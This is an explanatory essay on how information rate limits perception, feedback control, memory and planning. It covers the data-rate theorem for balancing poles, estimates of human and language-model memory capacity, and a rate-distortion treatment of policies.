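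At higher resolution, DeepSeek-OCR can transcribe longer texts before it breaks down, so the limit depends on the number of visual tokens. Information theory doesn't require a sudden breakdown. If the visual tokens could hold only half a page, an ideal system could transcribe that half correctly and leave the rest blank. DeepSeek-OCR fails more abruptly. Some of its failures may come from the length of its training sequences rather than from the images. Liang and colleagues found that all the modes they tested broke down between 8,000 and 10,500 text tokens, even though some modes use several times as many visual tokens as others. Wei and colleagues had trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

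### Is text too narrow a channel?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, argues that systems trained mainly on text will never reach human-level intelligence, and often supports this with a calculation. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte per second, which gives

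$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's estimate that all the text on the internet is also about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

The two totals are about equal, so the calculation doesn't show that text contains too few bytes. It also doesn't show that text arrives too slowly, because a computer that took in 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text during a 100-day training run would receive about 12 million bytes per second, six times as many as the child's eyes deliver. The child also can't use most of those visual bytes. LeCun makes this point in another context, arguing in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that a system should discard the details it can't predict and make its predictions from what remains.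 By that standard, the number of raw bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone learns from seeing.

The stronger version of the argument is about what the input contains. Brown University (2026) reports LeCun's view that AI needs to learn from images, video and audio to predict the results of its actions. Whether text can substitute for them depends on what people write down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that people systematically leave certain kinds of information out of image captions, and that models trained on those captions do badly at the corresponding kinds of reasoning. For example, someone captioning a photo of a family breakfast will write "pancakes with the kids" and not mention that the fork is to the left of the plate, though that would take only a few more words. The study also found that captioners included more of the missing information when given better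 instructions, so these omissions come from habit rather than the limited capacity of text.

Other distinctions are hard to put into words. Picking one face out of a million takes only 20 bits in principle, but people have no vocabulary for the differences that matter. The exact outline of a crumpled shirt is also hard to describe, except as a long list of coordinates. Text can encode any image if length doesn't matter, but hardly any of what people write does this. At six bits per character, the average ImageNet photograph would fill about 250,000 characters, as many as a short novel.

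Tasks differ in how much input they need. A script is enough to answer questions about how a film ends, and Dubois and colleagues estimate that a detailed one takes about 100 kilobytes, compared with ten gigabytes for the film. A robot folding a shirt needs the shirt's outline, and needs it again each time the shirt moves.

Text can still teach a model much that is useful for vision. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text alone, then connected them to an image encoder and gave them a relatively small amount of training with images. Raising the share of text about code, mathematics and science improved their later results on visual tests, up to a share of about 75%. Text describing how things look helped at first, but more of it soon added little.

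Han and colleagues infer that models acquire two separate abilities from text, one for perception and one for reasoning. With each of the three image encoders they used, reasoning about images improved with more reasoning text. Perception depended more on the encoder, and declined most when they removed the perception examples from the image training. These results are good evidence that the two abilities have different sources.

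Their statistical evidence is weaker. It comes from the test scores of 105 models with three billion parameters each. Han and colleagues classify general visual questions and reading text and charts as perception, and scores on the two correlated at 0.37. They classify questions that need outside knowledge and tasks such as counting and spatial puzzles as reasoning, and those scores correlated at 0.33. Correlations between the groups were close to zero or slightly negative. A correlation of 0.37 means one score accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other, so even tests in the same group have little in common. Han and colleagues call the division a simplification.

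The improvements were also modest. In a larger test, the researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens of text each. The model whose text had more reasoning and less visual description scored 38.6% on the visual tests, against 37.3% for the model trained on the mixture designed for language. Among smaller models asked to explain their answers, training only on code reasoning raised the share of sound explanations from 4.5% to 9.5%. Results from models this weak can show which abilities text helps to build, but they don't show much about how far text alone could take a much stronger model.

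## The minimum rate that feedback control needs

In perception, error falls smoothly as the information rate rises, and a threshold appears only when a task requires a fixed accuracy. But when the task is to control an unstable object, the error grows without limit if the information rate is below a certain minimum. Control theory gives that minimum exactly, so this is the clearest case of a bandwidth threshold for a single component.

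Feedback control is a repeated cycle of sensing an error and correcting it. Someone balancing a broom on one palm sees which way it leans, moves their hand to correct the lean, and looks again. If they stop, a small lean soon becomes a large one. A marble in a bowl needs no correction because it rolls back to the bottom by itself. The minimum rate applies only to systems like the broom, whose errors grow unless something corrects them.

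### One bit for every doubling

The simplest model of such a system is

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$$

Here *x*(*t*) is the error at step *t*, *u*(*t*) is the correction, and *a* is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows in one step. The system is unstable if |*a*| is greater than 1. A sensor measures the error and sends *R* bits per step to a controller, which chooses the correction.

Suppose that *a* is 1.5 and the controller has narrowed the error down to an interval 8 centimetres wide. One bit can indicate which half contains the error, which leaves an interval of 4 centimetres. The correction moves this interval towards zero but can't shrink it, because the controller has to apply the same correction wherever in the interval the error is. Meanwhile the instability stretches the interval to 6 centimetres. After the next bit and the next stretch, it is 4.5 centimetres wide. The interval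 shrinks by a quarter at each step, so the controller can bring the error to zero. If *a* were 3, the same bit would leave an interval of 12 centimetres after one step and 18 after two.

The general argument counts messages. In *t* steps the controller can receive at most $2^{Rt}$ different sequences of messages, so it can respond with at most $2^{Rt}$ different sequences of corrections. If the error starts somewhere in an interval of width *L*, at least one of those sequences has to serve starting points with a total width of at least $L/2^{Rt}$. The instability stretches that width to

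$$\left(\frac{|a|}{2^R}\right)^t L$$

which shrinks only if

$$R > \log_2 |a|$$

This is the data-rate theorem. It requires more than 0.58 bits per step when *a* is 1.5, and more than 1.58 when *a* is 3. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019) credits the earliest versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. The argument only counts possible messages, so the theorem holds for every controller, regardless of memory or computing power.

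Most systems can go wrong in several ways at once. Engineers describe each way by an eigenvalue, the factor by which one particular pattern of error grows or shrinks per step. The general form of the theorem adds up the unstable ones:

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i|>1} \log_2|\lambda_i|$$

A system with eigenvalues of 1.5, 3 and 0.5 needs more than log₂ 1.5 + log₂ 3, or about 2.17, bits per step. The third pattern of error dies out by itself, so it requires no bits.

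In a continuous-time system whose error grows as $e^{\lambda t}$, the controller needs at least λ/ln 2 bits per second, because the error doubles every (ln 2)/λ seconds and each doubling requires one bit. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) uses the same kind of counting to show that making the error shrink as $e^{-\sigma t}$ takes at least (λ + σ)/ln 2 bits per second. Making the error shrink as fast as it would otherwise grow therefore takes at least twice the original minimum.

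### Balancing a pole

Take a pole of length *l* with all its mass at the top, which can fall only to the left or right. While the lean θ is small, gravity accelerates it in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \frac{g}{l}\,\theta$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth. One pattern of motion grows at the rate $\sqrt{g/l}$, and another dies away equally fast. Only the growing one needs information, so balancing the pole takes

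$$R > \frac{\sqrt{g/l}}{\ln 2}$$

bits per second.

| Pole | Time for an error to double | Minimum rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0.22 seconds | 4.5 |
| 10 centimetres | 0.07 seconds | 14.3 |
| 1 metre, on the Moon | 0.54 seconds | 1.8 |
| 1 metre, free to fall in any direction | 0.22 seconds | 9.0 |

The threshold therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent. An agent with a channel of 10 bits per second might balance any of these poles except the 10-centimetre one. Making that pole longer would help the agent balance it, but making the agent more intelligent wouldn't. Similarly, tightrope walkers carry a long bar because it makes them topple more slowly, which gives them more time to correct each lean.

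A standing person is very roughly a pole with its mass a metre above the floor, so staying upright takes at least 9 bits per second. The true minimum is probably higher, because a body also bends at the knees and hips, and each joint can add another unstable pattern of movement. Paradromics' method of counting joint positions gave totals between about 48 and 465 bits per second, but it measures something different, since a body can make many movements that have nothing to do with preventing a fall.

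Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theorem on a real pendulum, an 18-centimetre sheet of plywood that two small propellers held upright. The theorem's minimum rate for this pendulum was 10.56 bits per second, but messages containing only 8.66 bits per second were enough to keep it upright.

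The rest of the information was in the timing. The sensor sent a message only when the error in the controller's estimate reached a preset size. Its arrival therefore revealed the error's size, and a single bit gave the direction. The theorem counts the information in both the timing and the content of messages, so the experiment didn't contradict it. But an estimate of a system's input rate based only on the content of its messages may be too low.

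Delay makes a message's timing less informative. When messages could take up to 15 milliseconds to arrive instead of 6, each had to contain seven bits instead of one. In the idealised theory, which leaves out disturbances, timing gives no net saving once the delay is as long as the error's doubling time.

### When messages get lost

Shannon's coding theorem shows that a sender can approach a noisy channel's capacity by using long blocks, but a controller balancing a pole can't wait for a long block to end, because the pole keeps falling. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, show that ordinary capacity therefore isn't enough to judge a channel used for control.

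In their example *a* is 1.5, and a small random push disturbs the system at every step. The channel can send a number with unlimited decimal places, so its capacity is infinite, but it loses half of its messages at random. Whenever a message arrives, the controller cancels the whole of the reported error. During a run of *k* losses, the error grows by a factor of $1.5^k$ and its square by $2.25^k$. Such a run has a probability of about $1/2^k$, so it contributes to the average squared error in proportion to

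$$\left(\frac{2.25}{2}\right)^k = \left(\frac{9}{8}\right)^k$$

Longer runs of losses contribute more and more to the average squared error, which grows without limit. If no push exceeds half a unit, a channel that carries one bit per step and never loses it can keep the same system within two units of zero forever.

The average size of the error stays bounded even on the lossy channel, because 1.5/2 is less than 1. Whether the channel is good enough therefore depends on how much rare, large errors matter, and they matter a great deal for a robot that breaks when it falls.

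Watching through the lossy channel is easier than controlling the system through it. A lost message leaves the watcher wrong for a moment but doesn't change what the system does next, whereas a controller's mistake becomes part of the error it has to correct later.

Sahai and Mitter replace ordinary capacity with anytime capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry bits while the chance of an uncorrected mistake in anything sent *d* or more steps ago falls at least as fast as $2^{-\alpha d}$. A higher α means that mistakes must be corrected sooner. Keeping the average squared error bounded requires an α of $2\log_2|a|$, which is 1.17 when *a* is 1.5. On the lossy channel, the chance of hearing nothing for *d* steps is $2^{-d}$, so α can't exceed 1.

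Sahai and Mitter show in the second part of the same work that different bits may need different reliability. In their example, information about two errors, which grow by factors of $2^{0.34}$ and $2^{0.05}$ per step, is sent over a channel that loses 40% of its bits. Controlling both errors takes about 0.39 bits per step, which is below the channel's capacity of 0.6. But if very large errors are so harmful that the average cubed error has to stay bounded, control fails when all bits are treated the same, because the channel can carry only 0.38 bits per step with the reliability that the faster-growing error needs. Giving priority to the bits about that error makes control possible. Sahai and Mitter conclude that "no single number can adequately summarize the channel". Mohanty's formula gives sensing and acting one capacity each, so it isn't enough to determine whether an unreliable channel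 is good enough for control.

The theorem allows rates such as 0.58 bits per step, but a simple controller receives one of a fixed number of messages at each step. The smallest number of messages that works was an open question until 2018, when Kostina, Peres and colleagues proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that it is *a* rounded down to a whole number, plus one. Two messages, or one bit, are therefore enough when *a* is at least 1 but less than 2, a range that covers many real systems. If *a* is 3, the controller needs four messages.

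If every disturbance is below a known limit, the controller needs only the sign of the error, positive or negative. But random disturbances are occasionally enormous and can throw the error far outside the expected range. To handle this, the best earlier scheme of this kind used one more message than the theoretical minimum. Kostina and colleagues instead use the same bit for two purposes. It usually gives the sign of the error, but at scheduled times it indicates whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again.

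### Fast loops and slow loops

A high rate can't make up for a late correction. Consider an object that drifts when pushed but doesn't topple (*a* is 1), and suppose that each push moves it by at most one unit. If corrections come *T* steps late and the channel carries *R* bits per step, the worst error is

$$T + \frac{1}{2^R - 1}$$

With a delay of three steps, raising the rate from one bit to three reduces the worst error from 4 to 3.14, and no rate can reduce it below 3. Cutting the delay to one step reduces the worst error to 2, even at a rate of one bit.

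Nakahira and colleagues divide human steering errors into the same two parts in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2021). They had people steer along a winding trail in a driving game while a motor jolted the steering wheel to imitate bumps. In some trials they delayed the effect of the wheel or made its control coarser. When people faced bumps and turns together, their error was roughly the sum of the errors from each alone, which suggests that two control loops work side by side with little interference.

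In this model, a fast but inaccurate reflex loop handles the bumps, which come without warning, while a slower, more accurate planning loop follows the trail. Drivers can see a turn coming, so a delay in planning does little harm if it is shorter than the time between seeing the turn and reaching it. This division suits the anatomy of nerves, because a nerve of a given thickness can contain either a few thick, fast fibres or many thin, slow ones, which carry more information in total.

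Eye movements show a similar division. A reflex driven by the inner ear turns the eyes to compensate for head movements within about 10 milliseconds, whereas visual tracking of a moving object has a delay of about 100 milliseconds. People can therefore read a sign while shaking their heads, but not when someone shakes the sign equally fast. A 100-millisecond delay would also make short poles hard to balance. In that time, the lean of a 1-metre pole grows by 37%, and that of a 10-centimetre pole by 170%.

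Robot engineers have arrived at a similar arrangement. *Helix*, an AI model that the robotics company Figure introduced in 2025, consists of two networks. The larger one, with seven billion parameters, interprets the scene and spoken or written instructions seven to nine times a second. The smaller one, with 80 million parameters, controls the upper body, including the individual fingers, 200 times a second. It uses the larger network's latest description of the goal without waiting for a new one. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the next version, which also controls the legs. This version adds a third network, with ten million parameters, that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

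If a humanoid's centre of mass is about a metre above the floor, an uncorrected lean grows by nearly half between updates when there are eight a second, and by only 0.3% when there are 1,000. Each update can contain many bits, but even at one bit each, eight updates a second would exceed the 4.5 bits per second that the theorem requires in one plane, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why a robot needs the fast loop. A better explanation is that the large network takes time to compute its answer, while a stumble or a knock needs correcting at once.

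### Stability and skill

A system that meets the minimum rate can still perform badly. Suppose that pushes move the error by at most *B* per step and that the sensor can send *N* different messages. By the reasoning that Kostina and colleagues give for two messages, the controller can keep the error within

$$\frac{B}{1 - |a|/N}$$

of zero. With *a* at 1.5 and pushes of up to half a unit, two messages keep the error within 2 units, four within 0.8 and eight within 0.62. Even unlimited messages can't guarantee less than 0.5, because the next push is always unknown. If *a* rises to 1.9, two messages still prevent the error from growing without limit, but it may reach 10. So there is a sharp threshold for stability, and above it more bits bring smaller and smaller improvements.

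The best way to control something also depends on how much error the task allows. In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues had people steer along roads of different widths while visual and physical disturbances pushed them off course. They found a trade-off between stability and efficiency that depended on road width.

Other skills depend on what a system has learned, and a robot that keeps its balance may still lack them. In autumn 2026, Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes where the robot had never been. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the model completed 56% of its tasks, which included making beds and folding towels. An otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on a large collection of recorded human activity completed 8%, so the difference came from training.

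The proof covers only systems with a definite rate of error growth. In *Embodied cognition, embodied regulation, and the Data Rate Theorem*, Wallace (2014) extends the theorem to cognition in general and draws analogies with mental disorders. These extensions are speculative. Even for physical systems, the pole formula assumes a small lean and motors strong enough to correct it. Once the pole leans too far for the motors to correct, more information doesn't help.

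### How far a good model can replace sensing

Someone who knows exactly how a pole falls still can't balance it blindfolded for long. Suppose a controller has a perfect model of a 1-metre pole and knows its starting lean to within a thousandth of a degree. The uncertainty in the lean doubles every 0.22 seconds, so it reaches ten degrees in about three seconds. Knowing the starting lean a million times more accurately would add only 4.4 seconds.

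A model helps much more with predictable disturbances. A robot that knows the weight of a box can brace itself before lifting it, which needs no new information at that moment. Sahai and Mitter give an extreme case, simpler than most real ones, in which the error starts at exactly zero and quadruples at each step, and every disturbance is either +1 or −1. The usual formula would require two bits per step, but one is enough because the controller only has to learn which disturbance occurred and can then cancel it completely.

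A poor model raises the minimum rate. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, calculate the increase for controllers that have only a range for *a* and don't narrow it as they run. If *a* could be anything from 1.65 to 2.35, such a controller needs more than 1.28 bits per step. The minimum would be 1 bit if *a* were known to be exactly 2, and only 1.23 bits even if *a* were known to be 2.35, the most unstable value in the range. The extra bits compensate for not knowing how much the instability will enlarge each error.

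If the margin is 1 or more in either direction, no rate is enough for these controllers. Suppose that *a* could be anything from 2 to 4 and a perfectly precise sensor reports an error of 5 centimetres. Without a correction, the next error would be between 10 and 20 centimetres. The best correction is 15 centimetres, which could still leave an error of up to 5 centimetres in either direction. A faster or more precise sensor wouldn't improve on that, but a better estimate of *a* would.

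## How memory depends on rate, time and storage

A bit that reaches a pole-balancing controller too late is useless, but a fact learned late can still be remembered. Someone who learns the capital of Mongolia at 40 can know it at 50 as well as someone who learned it at ten. A slower channel therefore usually delays what a system can remember without reducing it, unless the system forgets, its knowledge goes out of date, or it runs out of time.

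Working memory, which holds what a person or machine needs during a task, depends on speed more directly than long-term memory does. If someone dictates a phone number at one digit a minute, a listener who doesn't keep repeating the digits will forget the first before hearing the last.

In a well-known model by the psychologists Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin, long-term memory is a practically unlimited store that receives information from short-term memory. *Mathematical modeling of human memory* explains that this transfer continues for as long as a person attends to an item, and that longer attention leaves a stronger trace.

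### Storage and supply

The amount in long-term memory can't exceed either the space available or the amount that has come in and stayed:

$$M \le \min(S,\; f R T)$$

Here *M* is the stored total in bits, *S* the storage capacity, *R* the input rate, *T* the time spent learning and *f* the fraction of the input that the system retains. This formula takes the minimum of two amounts, whereas Mohanty's takes the minimum of two rates. A learner who retains everything stores ten million bits in 12 days at 10 bits per second, and in 116 days at 1 bit per second. If the storage capacity is only five million bits, the learner stops there at either rate.

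The fraction retained, *f*, depends on the rate, *R*. A person who reads twice as fast has half as long to attend to each sentence, so doubling *R* may lower *f* and add little to memory.

### A human lifetime in gigabytes

At 10 bits per second, the round figure for human behaviour, a person would take in about 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes, in 100 years. Zheng and Meister make the same estimate for someone who memorises around the clock. They describe 10 bits per second as the pace of a Speed Cards champion, although the record rate of 17.7 bits per second would give 7 gigabytes.

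To estimate storage, they multiply the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, by about five bits each. This gives an upper bound of about 50 terabytes (62 without their rounding), more than 10,000 times the lifetime input. They consider this a vast overestimate, because it assumes that any combination of connection strengths would make a working brain. But on these figures, capacity would have to be thousands of times smaller before storage, rather than time, became the limit.

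The conclusion depends on how much the brain discards before storing anything. If it kept the 100 million bits per second that one optic nerve can carry, it would fill 50 terabytes in about two months. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious stimuli might shape the synapses without passing through the limit of 10 bits per second, but they know of no convincing account of how. A moderate extra flow wouldn't change the conclusion, since even Paradromics' highest figure for posture, 465 bits per second, adds up to only 183 gigabytes over a century.

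Feats of seemingly photographic memory mostly fit the low rate too. Zheng and Meister discuss an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he took in 10,000 bits during the 45-minute flight, or about 4 bits per second. A 1970 report, however, described a person who could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, which would require over 80 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because nobody has published a supporting result since.

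Counting synapses also assumes that memories are stored in them. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The brain replaces most of its proteins within months. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the small outgrowths that carry synapses are replaced within two weeks. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses are dismantled during metamorphosis. Cook's proposal that the gene-reading machinery in the cell nucleus also stores memories is speculative, but if something other than synapses holds lasting memories, the 50 terabytes don't measure *S*.

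### How fast lasting memories accumulate

The psychologist Thomas Landauer measured what people remember, which let him avoid the question of hardware. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes this work, which Landauer published in 1986. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many tests were multiple-choice, so people could earn marks with even a vague memory. To allow for lucky or intelligent guesses, Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He divided the information remembered by the study time and got nearly 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

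One of Landauer's methods treats each remembered picture as a random code. Suppose someone studies 1,000 pictures and later has to pick the old picture from a pair. With 10-bit codes there are only 1,024 possibilities, so the new picture has a 62% chance of matching some stored code, in which case the person has to guess. With 14-bit codes the chance of a match is 6%. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* reports that adults in one large experiment chose correctly 93% of the time, which by this method takes 13.8 bits per picture, enough to recognise a picture but far too few to redraw it.

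Someone learning 2 bits per second for 16 hours a day would accumulate 2.9 billion bits, or about 370 megabytes, in 70 years. Merkle gives a lifetime total of somewhat over a billion bits, which is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten and excludes skills such as riding a bicycle.

If people take in 10 bits per second and keep 2, the fraction they keep, *f*, is 0.2. For a reader who takes in 40 bits per second and still keeps 2, *f* is 0.05. If Landauer's rate is the same for all material, faster input wouldn't help ordinary learners much. Memory champions do far better over a few minutes, but they have trained for years, and a test after five minutes is weak evidence of what they will remember next year.

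A first language takes little of this capacity. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned roughly 12.5 million bits of information about the language. Nearly all of that is word meanings, assuming 40,000 words at 300 bits each. Grammar needs about 700 bits. Their estimates of the total range from 0.8 million to 40 million bits, mainly because nobody knows how many bits a meaning takes.

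Their best guess works out to about 1,900 bits a day over 18 years, which a channel of 10 bits per second could deliver in just over three minutes. Children hear hours of speech a day, so input rate probably isn't what makes learning a language slow. People rarely tell them what a word means, so they have to work it out from many uses.

### When forgetting sets a ceiling

Landauer's lifetime total assumes that whatever survives for a few days survives for good. Suppose instead that the store gains *r* bits a year and loses a fraction *d* of its contents. It stops growing when the losses equal the gains, at

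$$M^* = \frac{r}{d}$$

At 2 bits per second for 16 hours a day, *r* is about 42 million bits a year. If people forgot 10% of their memories each year, the store would level off at 420 million bits, or 53 megabytes. It would reach half of that in under seven years and 90% in about 22. Someone who learned at half the speed would level off at 210 million bits, however long they kept learning. Here the rate does impose a threshold, because anyone who needs to hold 300 million bits at once has to store at least 30 million a year.

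A constant fractional loss is an idealisation. Hermann Ebbinghaus began the experimental study of memory in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables and measuring how much effort he saved when he relearned them between 20 minutes and a month later (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996, *100 Years of Forgetting*). He forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

If old memories become safer in this way, the ceiling may disappear. For example, if the fraction of a memory left after *a* years is $1/\sqrt{1+a}$, the store holds 4.6 years' worth of input after ten years, 10.8 after 40 and 14.9 after 70, and it grows without limit. But a person who learns half as fast still has half as much at any given age, and because lifetimes are finite, that difference is permanent.

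Knowledge can also go out of date even when memory is perfect. Suppose a shop's price list contains 10,000 bits and 2% of it changes every week. An assistant who can learn 200 bits a week can keep up, while one who learns 100 will eventually know only half of the current prices, however long they work there. More storage wouldn't help the slower assistant. Nor would it help the robot in billjackson7's example, which has the same problem because its objects shake out of place before it can finish arranging them.

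### How many bits a parameter can hold

A language model stores lasting memories in its parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this storage capacity by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen at random from 2,048 options, which is 11 bits, so a sequence contained 704 bits. Because the sequences had no patterns to learn, a model could predict a particular one only by memorising it. The researchers calculated how many bits were needed to write down the sequences using the model's predictions, and counted the bits saved as memory.

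Each model memorised more as it was trained on more sequences, until it reached a plateau at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models memorised.

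The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task and the training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, each of which contains about 47.6 bits apart from the name, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). The models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per parameter in small add-ons to a trained model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits and cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

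In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers trained their models too little and didn't tune the training carefully enough. They showed models each fact up to 40,000 times and found that the number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of its internal lists of numbers. But the model also needs a separate list of parameters for every name, and in their experiments more facts meant more names, so that part of the model grew at least in proportion to the facts. However good the training, parameters of 16 bits each also can't hold more than 16 bits of random facts each.

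In large models, storage rather than supply limits how much can be memorised. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 29 billion bits, coincidentally close to the 32 billion that a person could take in over a century. If a token has about four characters and each character carries one bit, the training text contained 60 trillion bits, some 2,000 times the model's capacity. Sending the text faster would shorten the training but wouldn't let the model memorise more. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the models behind the 3.6-bit figure, which had at most 20 million parameters, although a related prediction, about how easily one can tell whether a text was in the training data, was fairly accurate at 1.5 billion.

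A model can benefit from ordinary text without memorising all of it. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceeded their models' capacity, the models retained less about individual passages and began to generalise.

### Knowledge and code need different balances

If facts take up more space than general skills, the best size for a model should depend on what it is for. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. In terms of the memory formula, the developer gives up supply to get more storage.

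At each of nine training budgets, they looked for the model size that did best on questions about facts and on programming tasks. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for programming. To check whether this only reflected the training text, which was 58% factual documents and 20% code, they varied the proportions. Adding more code increased the best size for programming, but factual questions still needed more parameters when the proportions of factual text and code were equal. They suggest that this is because facts are harder to compress.

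The experiments used code as a stand-in for reasoning, and other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. They also varied the mixture only at the smallest budget. The choice of test text changed the estimated best size by more than 30% at that budget, but by only a little over 10% at the three largest. Still, the results are evidence against treating memory and reasoning as one quantity that grows at the same rate with every resource.

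### Training text and task text

A language model takes in text in two ways. Training text changes the parameters, and its effects last as long as the model does. Task text, such as a question or an attached report, goes into the model's context, the text it can refer to while it works. Task text normally leaves the parameters unchanged, and the model retains nothing from it after the session unless a program saves a record.

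A single input rate for a language model is therefore ambiguous. A model might take in 12 million bytes per second in training, as in the earlier 100-day example, and then receive 10 bits per second from someone typing a question. The slow typing doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

A model's context works like working memory and has its own version of the formula. The text available during a task can't exceed either the context length or the input rate multiplied by the time spent reading. If the context holds 200,000 tokens and text arrives at 1,000 tokens per second, it is full after 200 seconds. Faster input would fill it sooner, but a report longer than 200,000 tokens still wouldn't fit in full, so the model might have to summarise the early chapters.

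Retrieval, in which a system searches an outside store and copies what it finds into its context, makes *S* almost as large as anyone wants. The request can often go through a narrow channel because it only has to identify the right page, but the page itself has to come through the input channel and fit into the context. The system also has to know what to ask for, just as a doctor with a complete medical library needs some idea of what is wrong with the patient.

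Copying adds a starting amount *K* to the supply:

$$M \le \min(S,\; K + fRT)$$

An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter is a 16-gigabyte file that contains everything the model learned in months of training. A new machine can receive it in about two minutes over a connection of a billion bits per second. People also inherit information through their genes, but Zheng and Meister put it at no more than 0.8 gigabytes, and it includes nothing their parents learned. At Landauer's 2 bits per second, teaching another person a billion bits of memories would take 16 years without a break.

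Copies can also read in parallel. *From AGI to ASI* calculates that if recent growth in computing power and efficiency continued for ten years, it would be possible to run, for every AI system running today, more copies than there are people. A thousand copies that each read a different book take in text a thousand times as fast as one. Sharing what they read is slower. If each copy writes a one-page summary, any of them can read all thousand pages, but whatever the summaries leave out is known only to the copy that read the book, and only until its session ends.

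## How planning depends on messages, computation and delay

Planning means comparing possible sequences of actions before taking any of them. For example, someone loading a car is planning if they work out beforehand that the pram has to go in first, instead of finding out by trial and error. A planner has to receive the problem and express the answer, but both can be short even if the computation between them is enormous. Good planning is therefore possible at very low input and output rates, as long as the problem doesn't change during the computation and the planner already has the facts it needs.

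### Small choices from large searches

A chess move carries at most about five bits, so each player sends at most about 200 bits in a game of 40 moves. The starting position is always the same, so the two players exchange at most about 400 bits in total. That is 50 bytes, enough to store one short sentence as plain text.

Reporting a choice among 35 legal chess moves takes only about five bits, but making that choice can require a very large search. If every position offers 35 moves and a player looks three moves ahead for each side, there are 35<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.8 billion, possible sequences. A chess program can skip most of them because one strong reply is enough to rule out a bad move. But even if it always tries the best moves first, it still has to examine about 86,000 sequences to be sure of its choice.

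The number of bits also doesn't measure how good a move is. A grandmaster sends fewer bits per move than the full five sent by a player who picks moves at random, because good moves are easier to predict. At ten bits per second, a player could send about two moves a second, far more than any serious game needs.

### A policy as a channel

A low rate can still prevent a planner from matching its actions to its circumstances. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, survey a way to calculate how much this costs. They start from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and treat it as a communication channel from situations to actions. The best policy at rate *R* solves

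$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[Q(S,A)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(S;A) \le R$$

Here *S* is the situation, *A* the action, and *Q* the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action in that situation. The mutual information *I*(*S*;*A*) is the average number of bits that the action reveals about the situation.

Suppose that a sorter handles four equally common kinds of parcel, each with its own chute, and earns one point for each parcel that goes down the right one. A policy that is right with probability *p* and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three chutes has

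$$I(S;A) = 2 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{3}$$

Solving this for *p* gives the best possible score at each rate.

| Bits per parcel | Parcels in the right chute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | 93% |
| 2 | 100% |

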